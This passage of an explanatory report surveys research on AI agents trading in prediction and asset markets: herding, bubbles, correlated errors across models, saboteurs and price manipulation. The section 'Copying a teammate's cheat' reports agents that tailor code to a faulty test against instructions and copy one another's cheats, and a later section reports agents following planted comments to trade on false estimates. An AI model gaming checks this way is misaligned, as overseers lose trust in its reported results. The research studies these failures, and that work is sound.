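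Early choices had a lasting effect. In all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the independent agents' recommendations did. When the order was random, this was true of 12 models. A song could therefore succeed in one world and fail in another because of chance differences in early recommendations. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, results varied between worlds more than twice as much as they had among people.

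People also corrected themselves over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. The models showed no such trend when popular songs came first. Some of their worlds moved closer to independent judgment and others moved away, with an average change near zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that the models might still correct themselves over a longer run.

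More capable models tended to show less divergence. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when they didn't. Three reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people when popular songs came first. But less susceptible models didn't necessarily correct an early accident.

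The comparison with people is rough, because the Music Lab volunteers listened to real songs, chose how many to try and saw a different layout. An agent that has to pick four songs from a list of titles also has little information besides the counts, so using them may be sensible. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear.

### Do prices explain the difference?

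Price movements don't seem to explain why the models in Hansen and Lee's market didn't herd. In theory, they could account for the difference between the two experiments, because a trader pays a higher price to agree with the crowd, while recommending a popular song costs nothing. But when the price was fixed at 50, the models still followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time, even though following the crowd cost nothing extra and was the best choice in more than a third of decisions.

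So the price can't be what held the models back, and the cause must be some other difference between the experiments. The price still affects how much damage herding does, because people can make money by correcting a mistaken market price but not by correcting a song chart.

The most likely explanation is how clear the agents' own information was. Hansen and Lee told each agent that its signal was right 70 percent of the time, and a one-line calculation turned that into a value to compare with the price. The song experiment gave agents titles with no such number, and it had no correct answer and no reward for accuracy. The crowd's information was also easier to read in the song experiment, which showed a running total instead of a list of purchases and sales. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because the song experiment included newer and more capable models,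 and those herded less than the others.

Agents with private information can still follow the crowd if they talk before deciding, though. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but facts that individual agents hold alone show that the other is better. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When groups chose wrongly, either the agents with decisive facts didn't press them or the others sided with the apparent consensus.

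A forecasting agent is somewhere between these cases. It usually has news articles rather than a signal of known accuracy, and it can read the price as easily as a popularity count. It resembles the agents in Hansen and Lee's market if it estimates a probability from the articles before looking at the price, but it may behave more like the agents choosing songs if it looks at the price first and has only a vague impression of the news. An experiment could test this by replacing the coloured signals with articles of known reliability and leaving the rest of the market unchanged.

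Herding could also affect which questions agents trade. An agent choosing from hundreds of open markets sorted by trading volume faces much the same choice as one choosing from 48 titles with the most popular listed first. The busiest questions would attract still more research, while the price on a neglected question might depend on one or two traders.

### Do AI traders create bubbles?

In a bubble, an asset's price climbs far above its value because traders expect others to pay even more. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a market that often produces bubbles among people. Twenty copies of one model traded an asset for 30 periods. The asset paid a dividend each period, and the researchers bought it back at the end for 14, its correct value throughout.

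When the traders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price typically stayed within about 1 of the correct value of 14. It was typically off by about 4 with Grok-2 and 5 with GPT-3.5. Both models produced bubbles, though GPT-3.5's never burst. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was off by about 21. When Henning and colleagues put all six models into one market, the price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third.

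Newer models don't always behave better. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran markets of six agents with 15 different models for 50 periods. The agents forecast the next price instead of trading, and their forecasts set the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's correct value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a mistake shared by all traders produces a price close to their forecast.

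Four models, o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, produced a bubble in every run, with prices reaching at least five times the correct value. Qwen3-32B did so in 40 percent of its runs, and five of six human groups had done so. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near the correct value of 60. The other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models that can project an accelerating trend but can't work out the correct value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning.

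The researchers then combined six different models in one market. Only two of them had formed bubbles in single-model markets, yet about half of 50 mixed runs produced one, sometimes after a long calm. Models that had forecast 60 in single-model markets changed their approach in mixed ones. When Gemini 3 Flash shared a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60, then inferred how the others were forecasting and followed the trend. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles formed and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but more cautiously, which slowed the bubbles down.

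Whether this counts as herding depends on what the agent is trying to predict. Saxena and colleagues paid for accurate forecasts of the price, and paid nothing for a forecast that missed by more than 7. An agent that forecast 60 while the price was near 200 would have been right about the asset's value but earned nothing. Some of the models also recognised the experiment, which dates from 2008. Gemini 3 Flash referred to the pricing formula, which the researchers had not given it.

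A prediction market is closer to the design that Henning and colleagues used, because the contract has a fixed payment at the end. A trader who holds the contract until then has no reason to pay more than the probability it assigns to the event, but one who plans to sell next week has to predict next week's price, as the agents in *Machine Spirits* did. A bubble is therefore more plausible in a market that closes in a year than in one that closes tomorrow, though the price can't exceed one dollar in either. If a bubble does start, AI agents may help spread it, because *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that they act on their stated expectations more directly than people do.

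### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also copy one another's methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. One of the tests was faulty and rejected correct programs, so an agent could pass only by tailoring its code to the test, which its instructions forbade. When agents on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

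Labeling the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. When a note in the record said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still copied it. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record gives them a method that works where honest code fails. The results support both explanations. Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat presented as a teammate's (all 84 did) than the same code presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

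In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Not all capable models behave this way, since Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

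These agents weren't trading, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But a company running a fleet of trading agents may well let them read a shared log of past trades. A profit in that log could work like the word "accepted" in Vaid's record and spread a method that makes money by breaking the market's rules or exploiting a badly worded contract. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this kind of feedback mathematically and find that the more agents defer to their peers, the more the fleet multiplies any harm. For example, if each agent's chance of misbehaving rises by half a percentage point for every point that the fleet's average rises, an outside influence that alone would add 10 points to each agent's chance adds 20 once the agents have reacted to one another.

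Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. In another experiment, where agents had been warned, 20 percent cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record showed that the cheat had passed.

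## Do AI traders make the same mistakes without seeing one another?

Agents can make the same mistake without knowing what one another have done, as the ten copies of one model did when they misread the cargo-ship reports.

The most direct cause of shared mistakes is using the same model. When two copies of a model read the same question, their answers differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a small news-reading forecaster twice on the same questions and found that its two probabilities differed by only 0.06 on average. Agents on different models can also agree, because developers train their models on much the same public text and then train them again to give answers that people or automated judges prefer. Agents that search the web before trading may also find the same articles, so one false report could mislead them all.

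### What a correlated crowd is worth

Suppose N forecasters make errors that average zero over many questions, each with variance σ². The variance of the group's average error is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N². If every pair of forecasters has an error correlation of ρ, each covariance is ρσ², so

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

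For M independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well as the correlated group:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 therefore count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation, ρ | N_eff for 10 agents | N_eff for 100 agents | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
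|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples, and its use for correlated forecasts to Clemen and Winkler in 1986.

N_eff measures how much averaging helps, not how accurate the group is. If a hundred agents guess at random, their errors are uncorrelated, so N_eff is 100 even though their forecasts contain no information. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the agents overstate every probability by ten points, their average will too, whatever ρ is.

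### Forty copies do no better than five

Begin and colleagues measured ρ in their LMSR market. Most of their agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and had one true and one false answer. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question, saw the price before each trade, and carried their winnings or losses through all 50 questions.

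The correlation between honest agents' errors was 0.70, and on many questions all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Herding might explain some of this, since the agents could see the price, but most of the agreement occurs even without a price to follow. When the researchers ran agents alone, the errors of Llama copies still had a correlation of 0.59. Across four model families, the average correlation for copies of the same model was 0.68.

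Adding agents made no visible difference to accuracy.

| Agents | Market accuracy | Measured N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The markets' margins of error are up to six percentage points either way, so the markets may be no worse than a single agent, but there is no evidence that they are better.

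A simple example reproduces this pattern. Suppose a model answers wrongly nine times in ten on the hardest 30 percent of questions, and one time in twenty on the rest. A single copy is right 69.5 percent of the time, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.72. A majority vote among many copies is right on only 70 percent of questions, because adding copies makes the vote more certain to be wrong on the hard questions.

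### Training for approved answers

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. Developers usually first train a model to imitate sample answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they then train it on pairs of answers to make the one a judge preferred more likely. Some developers publish versions of the model from before and after this step, so the researchers could compare the two.

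| Model | ρ before DPO | ρ after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before DPO. Guesses are uncorrelated, so the jump in its correlation after DPO may be exaggerated. The Tulu 3 models, from the research institute AllenAI, are better evidence. A final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation by another 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

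From this, Begin and colleagues conclude that markets become more uniform as developers align their models more closely with human preferences. The comparison is good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model answer alike, but it doesn't show whether a crowd of them becomes less accurate. Suppose that before DPO the model in the example was wrong 60 percent of the time on hard questions and 30 percent on the others. The correlation between copies would then have been only 0.08, but a large crowd would have got 70 percent of questions right, the same as after DPO. DPO would have raised each copy's accuracy from 61 to 69.5 percent, so the crowd would have lost nearly all its advantage over a single copy only because each copy had improved.

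Begin and colleagues report no market results from before and after DPO that could settle this. They also compared each model only with copies of itself, so their test can't show whether preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

### Three ways to make agents differ

The researchers tried to reduce the correlation in markets of ten honest agents. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and gave agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. They also measured the correlation between agents running on different models.

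| Agents | ρ | N_eff | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |
| Different models | 0.40 | about 2.2 | not reported |

Assigning roles to the agents was the easiest improvement, though the gain in accuracy was smaller than the margin of error. A higher N_eff can be misleading. When every agent ran at a temperature of 1.5, N_eff rose to 3.4 because the agents were closer to guessing, which made their errors more independent. Their individual accuracy fell to 62 percent.

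Begin and colleagues estimate that mixing Llama with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, raises N_eff to about 2.3. That would be right for ten agents that all ran on different models, but with five copies of Llama and five of Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs would still be copies of the same model, and N_eff would be about 1.9.

### Saboteurs that stop betting

Some of the markets included saboteurs, agents told to work out the true answer and bet against it. Begin and colleagues compared these markets with a debate in which agents read one another's arguments before answering. With one saboteur among ten agents, the debate was right 74 percent of the time and the market 68 percent. With nine, the debate fell to 44 percent, worse than a coin toss, and the market fell to 60 percent.

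In another test, saboteurs skipped their bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. They skipped almost half their trades, and accuracy with eight saboteurs rose from 55 to 77 percent. Begin and colleagues think the saboteurs held back because overturning a firm price costs too much.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers programmed the saboteurs to stop betting when the true answer cost more than $0.50. That rule relied on the correct answer, which a real saboteur wouldn't have. In a market with two answers, a price above $0.50 for the true one means the market is already right, so the rule withdrew saboteurs when they could have made it wrong. They kept betting when the price was lower, and a saboteur that had mistaken the false answer for the true one would then push the price the right way. This may be why the market did better with eight saboteurs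 than with ten honest agents. Cost was not much of an obstacle to sabotage either, since each agent started with $100 and, with b = 100, pushing the true answer from $0.65 down to $0.50 costs about $26.

All these results come from a short workshop paper on open models with at most 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA also targets misconceptions that models pick up from the same human writing, which probably raises the correlation. AI traders on live markets face questions that nobody can answer yet, and often use much larger models.

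### Agreeing because they are right

Two students who each get 95 percent on a test will give the same answer to most questions simply because both are usually right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) excluded this kind of agreement by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often they picked the same wrong answer.

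Kim and colleagues measured how often two AI models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, pairs did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

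Some of this agreement may be harmless. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, one wrong answer may be closer to the truth than the others, and better models would tend to choose it. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error.

Models could also make correlated errors because some questions are hard for all of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, almost the same as between different models in the TruthfulQA experiment, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Kohli then simulated judges that found the same items hard but otherwise erred independently.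 Shared difficulty explained only 13 to 34 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on the dataset.

Unanimous agreement among the models was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been among independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9 percent of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all make the same mistake. The same problem arises when nine agents running on different models all back the same side of a market.

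### Questions about the future

Kim and colleagues' method can't be used on yes-or-no contracts, because these have only one wrong answer, so any two forecasters who are wrong must agree. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, instead defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a site where people compete to forecast events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro says the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but 1.3 is the limit for any number of models with that correlation, and three are equivalent to about 1.2.

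Luck contributes to this correlation, though. Suppose two forecasters both know that a ship has a 60 percent chance of arriving on time, and both report 0.60. If the ship arrives on time, both forecasts are 0.40 too low, and if it doesn't, both are 0.60 too high. Their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

The Metaculus users' combined forecast allows a rough correction. Its average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If all of the users' error was luck that no forecaster could have avoided, removing it leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the models' own mistakes. Three models would then count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. That is still little diversity from three competing companies, but more than a correlation of 0.77 would give. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human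 forecasters from other research. A fairer test would measure individual people on the same questions.

The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely leaks, and the correlation was 0.78 without them. Leaks can distort comparisons between models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from the forecasting site Manifold, and a group of small models had 36 percent higher error than a group of large ones. The gap shrank to 9 percent on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

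All three of Spiro's models also overestimated the chance of "Yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. The correlation doesn't measure this constant bias, and averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove it.

The models may have learned some of these errors from people. Spiro compared the models' bias on five topics with Metaculus users' bias from before the release of ChatGPT and found a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both groups overestimated by 25 points. Five topics are too few to prove much, but the result is reason to doubt that human traders would always cancel out the models' mistakes.

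*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) reports more encouraging results from ten leading models that forecast 150 Kalshi markets without seeing the prices. The correlation between the size of a model's error and the size of the market price's error was only 0.19 to 0.41. This measure ignores the direction of the errors, so it can't be compared directly with Spiro's, but it suggests that the models and the market often did badly on different questions.

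Newer models from different companies can still make very similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting gave more distinctive ones. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, yet removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50 percent forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. With so few questions and no margins of error, the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of these gaps. Buying a forecast from a second company may therefore improve accuracy very little, depending on the company.

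### The floor that more traders can't lower

The variance of an average can also be written as two parts:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second, the variance floor, stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for fleets of agents built on the same foundation model, or general-purpose model. Their numbers are illustrative, but *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures the floor in an experiment.

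Researchers showed seven models 64 market situations that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its orders that the gap explained and compared what was left. One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more traders could reduce this to no lower than 0.010, so the correlation between traders' remainders, ρ, was a little under one half.

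The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general ability tests, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues call this a capability paradox because better individual models could make a market riskier.

But what is left of two models' orders after removing the gap can match without either model making an error, for example if both give sensible weight to analysts' opinions. The 21 pairs in the analysis also come from just seven models, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence.

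Whether agreement does harm depends on what the agents agree about. Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced noise traders. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each model received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The price tracked the value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. This improvement is unsurprising, because the models had roughly accurate estimates of the value and the noise traders didn't.

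The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments put the value below 100 and sold an asset it should have bought. The price now became less accurate as the models' share increased. With only models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time. With harmless comments, all three models had always traded in the right direction.

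The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may reflect obedience as much as misjudgement. Each market contained only one kind of model. This harsh test shows how much damage a shared false source could do, but not how often agents would believe one. In a prediction market, the equivalent would be a false news story that every agent's search returns first.

Ross and colleagues also separate what agents share because they run on the same model from what they share because they face the same circumstances. Mixing models reduces only the first. In the TruthfulQA experiment, for example, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so about 40 percent of the variance was common to all the models, 28 percent was specific to each model and 32 percent was random. With unlimited copies of each, one model would count as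 1.5 independent forecasters, two models as 1.9 and four as 2.1. Adding more models could not raise the count above 2.5.

Agents can also act alike because they share circumstances other than the news. In the simulated market, they started with identical portfolios, so they tended to run out of cash or stock at the same time, whichever model they used. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simulation of AI financial advisers. Making the automated trading rules less synchronised reduced market-wide selling, but spreading clients across more AI providers did not.

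## Can AI traders push a market forecast away from the truth?

Somebody could plant a false news story for every agent's search to find, or move the price directly by trading. In the market on the cargo ship, one trader might push the price the wrong way to draw others into mistakes, then bet against them. Another trader, such as a rival shipping line, might gain outside the market if a low price persuaded the port manager to give away the berth. A trader who knows nothing about the ship might also notice that some programs buy whenever the price rises, and buy first to sell to them.

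A manipulator with a reward outside the market is the hardest to deter because it will accept trading losses, and small distortions are cheap. In an LMSR market with b = 100 where the right price is 0.50, pushing the price to 0.55 costs 0.5 on average, to 0.60 costs 2.0, and to 0.70 costs 8.7. If other traders push the price back, the manipulator has to pay again to keep it distorted, so its total cost depends heavily on how quickly and fully they respond.

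### Bluffing

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) uses a two-player game to show how a trader can profit by bluffing. Alice and Bob trade in a market on whether two fair coins both landed heads. Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other. The price opens at the correct 0.25, then Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

Alice's coin is tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. She can honestly sell until the price is zero, or pretend to have heads by buying until it is 0.50. If Bob's coin is also tails, he moves the price to zero and her bluff fails. If his coin is heads, he raises the price, and Alice profits by selling until it is back at zero. With b = 100, her gains are as follows.

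| Alice's first trade | Bob's price if he has heads | Gain on first trade | Gain on second trade if Bob has heads | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, to 0 | 0 | 28.8 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Bluff, to 0.50 | 0.95 (trusting) | −40.5 | 299.6 | 109.2 |
| Bluff, to 0.50 | 0.75 (wary) | −40.5 | 138.6 | 28.8 |

If Bob trusts Alice, she earns almost four times as much by bluffing as by being honest. Bob knows this, so he can't simply believe her. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues calculate, Alice bluffs one time in three when her coin is tails. Bob therefore takes a price of 0.50 to mean a 75 percent chance that she has heads, which makes bluffing exactly as profitable for her as honesty.

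Bob's suspicion also delays true information. If both coins are heads and Alice has traded honestly, Bob still leaves the price at 0.75, and it reaches 1.00 only when she trades again. The price is always correct after her last trade, so the bluff misleads only people who use the forecast before then.

### When honesty pays

Whether traders have a reason to bluff depends on how their information is related. Chen and colleagues prove that honest early trading is the only equilibrium when traders' clues are independent given the outcome. In their example, customers trade in a market on whether a factory used good or bad materials, and each knows whether their own product broke. Products break 1 percent of the time with good materials and 10 percent with bad. Once the quality of the materials is known, one customer's breakage doesn't help predict another's.

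Honest trading is not an equilibrium when the clues are unconditionally independent, as with the two coins or with votes in an election. In those cases the clues combine to produce the outcome rather than reflecting one that already exists.

The proof relies on traders in an LMSR market sharing one price. Alice's final trade always brings the price to the level that both clues justify, so their total profit is fixed, and Alice earns the most when Bob earns the least. In the factory market, each clue partly replaces the other, so Bob earns the least when Alice has already revealed hers. With the coins, Bob's clue is worth more once he knows Alice's, so she wants to hide hers. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) also attributes the incentive to bluff to clues that complement each other in this way.

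In *Non-Myopic Strategies in Prediction Markets* (2008), Dimitrov and Sami had already proved that, under generic conditions in a two-trader model, trading honestly each time is not an equilibrium. *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008), a University of Michigan press release, explains their proposal to charge for later trades. Chen and colleagues developed this idea into a discount on later scores, which makes the price converge to the one that reflects all the traders' information. If there is no discount, the traders' clues are unconditionally independent and trading has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

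Like the factory clues, each cargo-ship report is right six times in ten, whatever happens to the ship. Honest trading is the better strategy there, but only slightly. Suppose a trader with no report raises the price from 0.50 to 0.60, as a favourable report would justify, and a second trader, who has a report, believes the bluff and responds. If the bluffer trades back at the end, it is only 0.08 worse off on average, so the bluff could become profitable if the second trader overreacted slightly.

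AI forecasters may not fit either case. If two agents run on the same model and misread the same article, their clues are related even once the outcome is fixed, so neither theorem applies. The theorems also assume that traders care only about profits in the market and know how everyone's clues are related.

### Do manipulators pay for their own correction?

Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make a market more accurate. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that a manipulator is in effect a noise trader, because its trades are unrelated to the asset's value. Informed traders can profit by trading against it, which draws more of them into the market and encourages them to research the question.

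Kyle's trading model shows how a manipulator could make prices more accurate. Suppose the noise and the asset's value each have a standard deviation of 1, and becoming informed costs a trader 0.15 per period. Two informed traders earn 0.236 each before that cost. A third would reduce everyone's earnings to 0.144, which is less than the cost, so nobody else joins. If a manipulator with unpredictable aims doubles the noise, profits double for any given number of informed traders. Two more then join, and each of the four earns 0.20. On average, the price now moves four fifths of the way to the true value instead of two thirds. A contract that opened at $0.50 and is worth $0.80 would trade at an average of $0.74 instead of $0.70.

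The improvement comes entirely from the newcomers, since extra noise alone does not make the price more accurate. The improvement would disappear if the informed traders colluded. If the newcomers were copies of a model already in the market, they would make the same errors as that model.

Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if other traders think the buyer may know something. But he claims that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average, across all the aims a manipulator might have. This requires traders to expect manipulation and to have the money and information to respond.

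Manipulators failed to mislead observers in one laboratory experiment but succeeded in another. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues rewarded some traders for misleading people who forecast the asset's value from its price. The manipulators tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators large advantages. Eight ordinary traders each had a clue that was right two times in three. In most rounds, they faced a manipulator who knew the outcome, held a third of the money and earned more when observers backed the wrong outcome, regardless of trading losses.

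Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the clues together was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, so the particular participants could account for some of the difference. They also fixed the number of traders and gave nobody a way to buy better information, which ruled out the response that Hanson and Oprea expect. Unaccepted bids and asks remained informative, so an observer could have learned something from the order book even when the trades were misleading.

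### Random shocks to 817 markets

Earlier field evidence suggested that traders quickly undo manipulation. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold, where users trade with a platform currency that they could convert into charitable donations.

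Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed one bet in each market in the first two groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in the first and lowering it by 5 in the second. They left the third group alone. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups. Because the assignment was random, any gap that remained later was an effect of the bets.

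The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Most of the first month's recovery came in the first week. Some kinds of market recovered faster than others.

| Characteristic | Gap after a week where it was present or high | Gap where it was absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
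| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5 percent level, but all four differences were in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts. An outside forecast gives traders something to compare the price with, and a busier market has more people to correct it. Even the quarter of markets with the most traders had undone only 37 percent of the shock after a week.

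These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers excluded any in which the bet would have cost more than about $2. At a price near 0.50, reversing such a bet would have earned a trader about ten cents on average, which is little reason to research a question. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi shifted prices by 4 points in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with bets averaging about $16. These prices seemed to recover faster, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data.

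The experiment is strong evidence that one modest trade can distort a quiet market for weeks. It measured the effect of particular trades, not whether the possibility of manipulation makes markets more accurate overall, so it doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea. Traders also had no warning that anyone was shocking prices, and they had little money to win from the bets. Still, the experiment shows that Hanson and Oprea's argument shouldn't reassure someone reading the price of a small market. The shocks persisted even though bots that look for mispriced contracts did a large share of the trading on Manifold.

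### A wealthy trader among followers

A manipulator with more money can keep pushing the forecast away from the truth. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. The ordinary traders received a noisy signal of the contract's true value at every step, while the whale always overvalued the contract.

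Smart and colleagues show that when the price is stable, its error equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in the whale's valuation. A whale with 40 percent of the money that values a contract 10 points too high therefore raises the price by 4 points. In the simulations, a whale needed about 40 percent of the money to cause a noticeable error. That figure depends on the settings, because the formula has no threshold and a smaller whale with a more extreme valuation could distort the price as much. The distortion also gave well-informed traders a chance to profit, as Hanson and Oprea would expect.

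The researchers then made the other traders herd by having them mix the market price into their own valuations. With a whale holding 30 percent of the money, weak or moderate herding barely slowed the price's recovery. When traders adopted the price as their valuation, recovery slowed and the price swung back and forth. Stubborn traders, who give their old opinion more weight than new information, also slowed recovery. But in markets without a whale, stubbornness made the price much less accurate only when the old opinion got more than about 80 percent of the weight.

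Real traders may recover less well from a shock, because weeks can pass without any news on a question. Herding could also make the distortion itself larger. If h is the weight that traders give the price, w is the whale's share of the money and D is the error in its valuation, the researchers' trading rule implies a lasting error of

wD / [w + (1 − w)(1 − h)].

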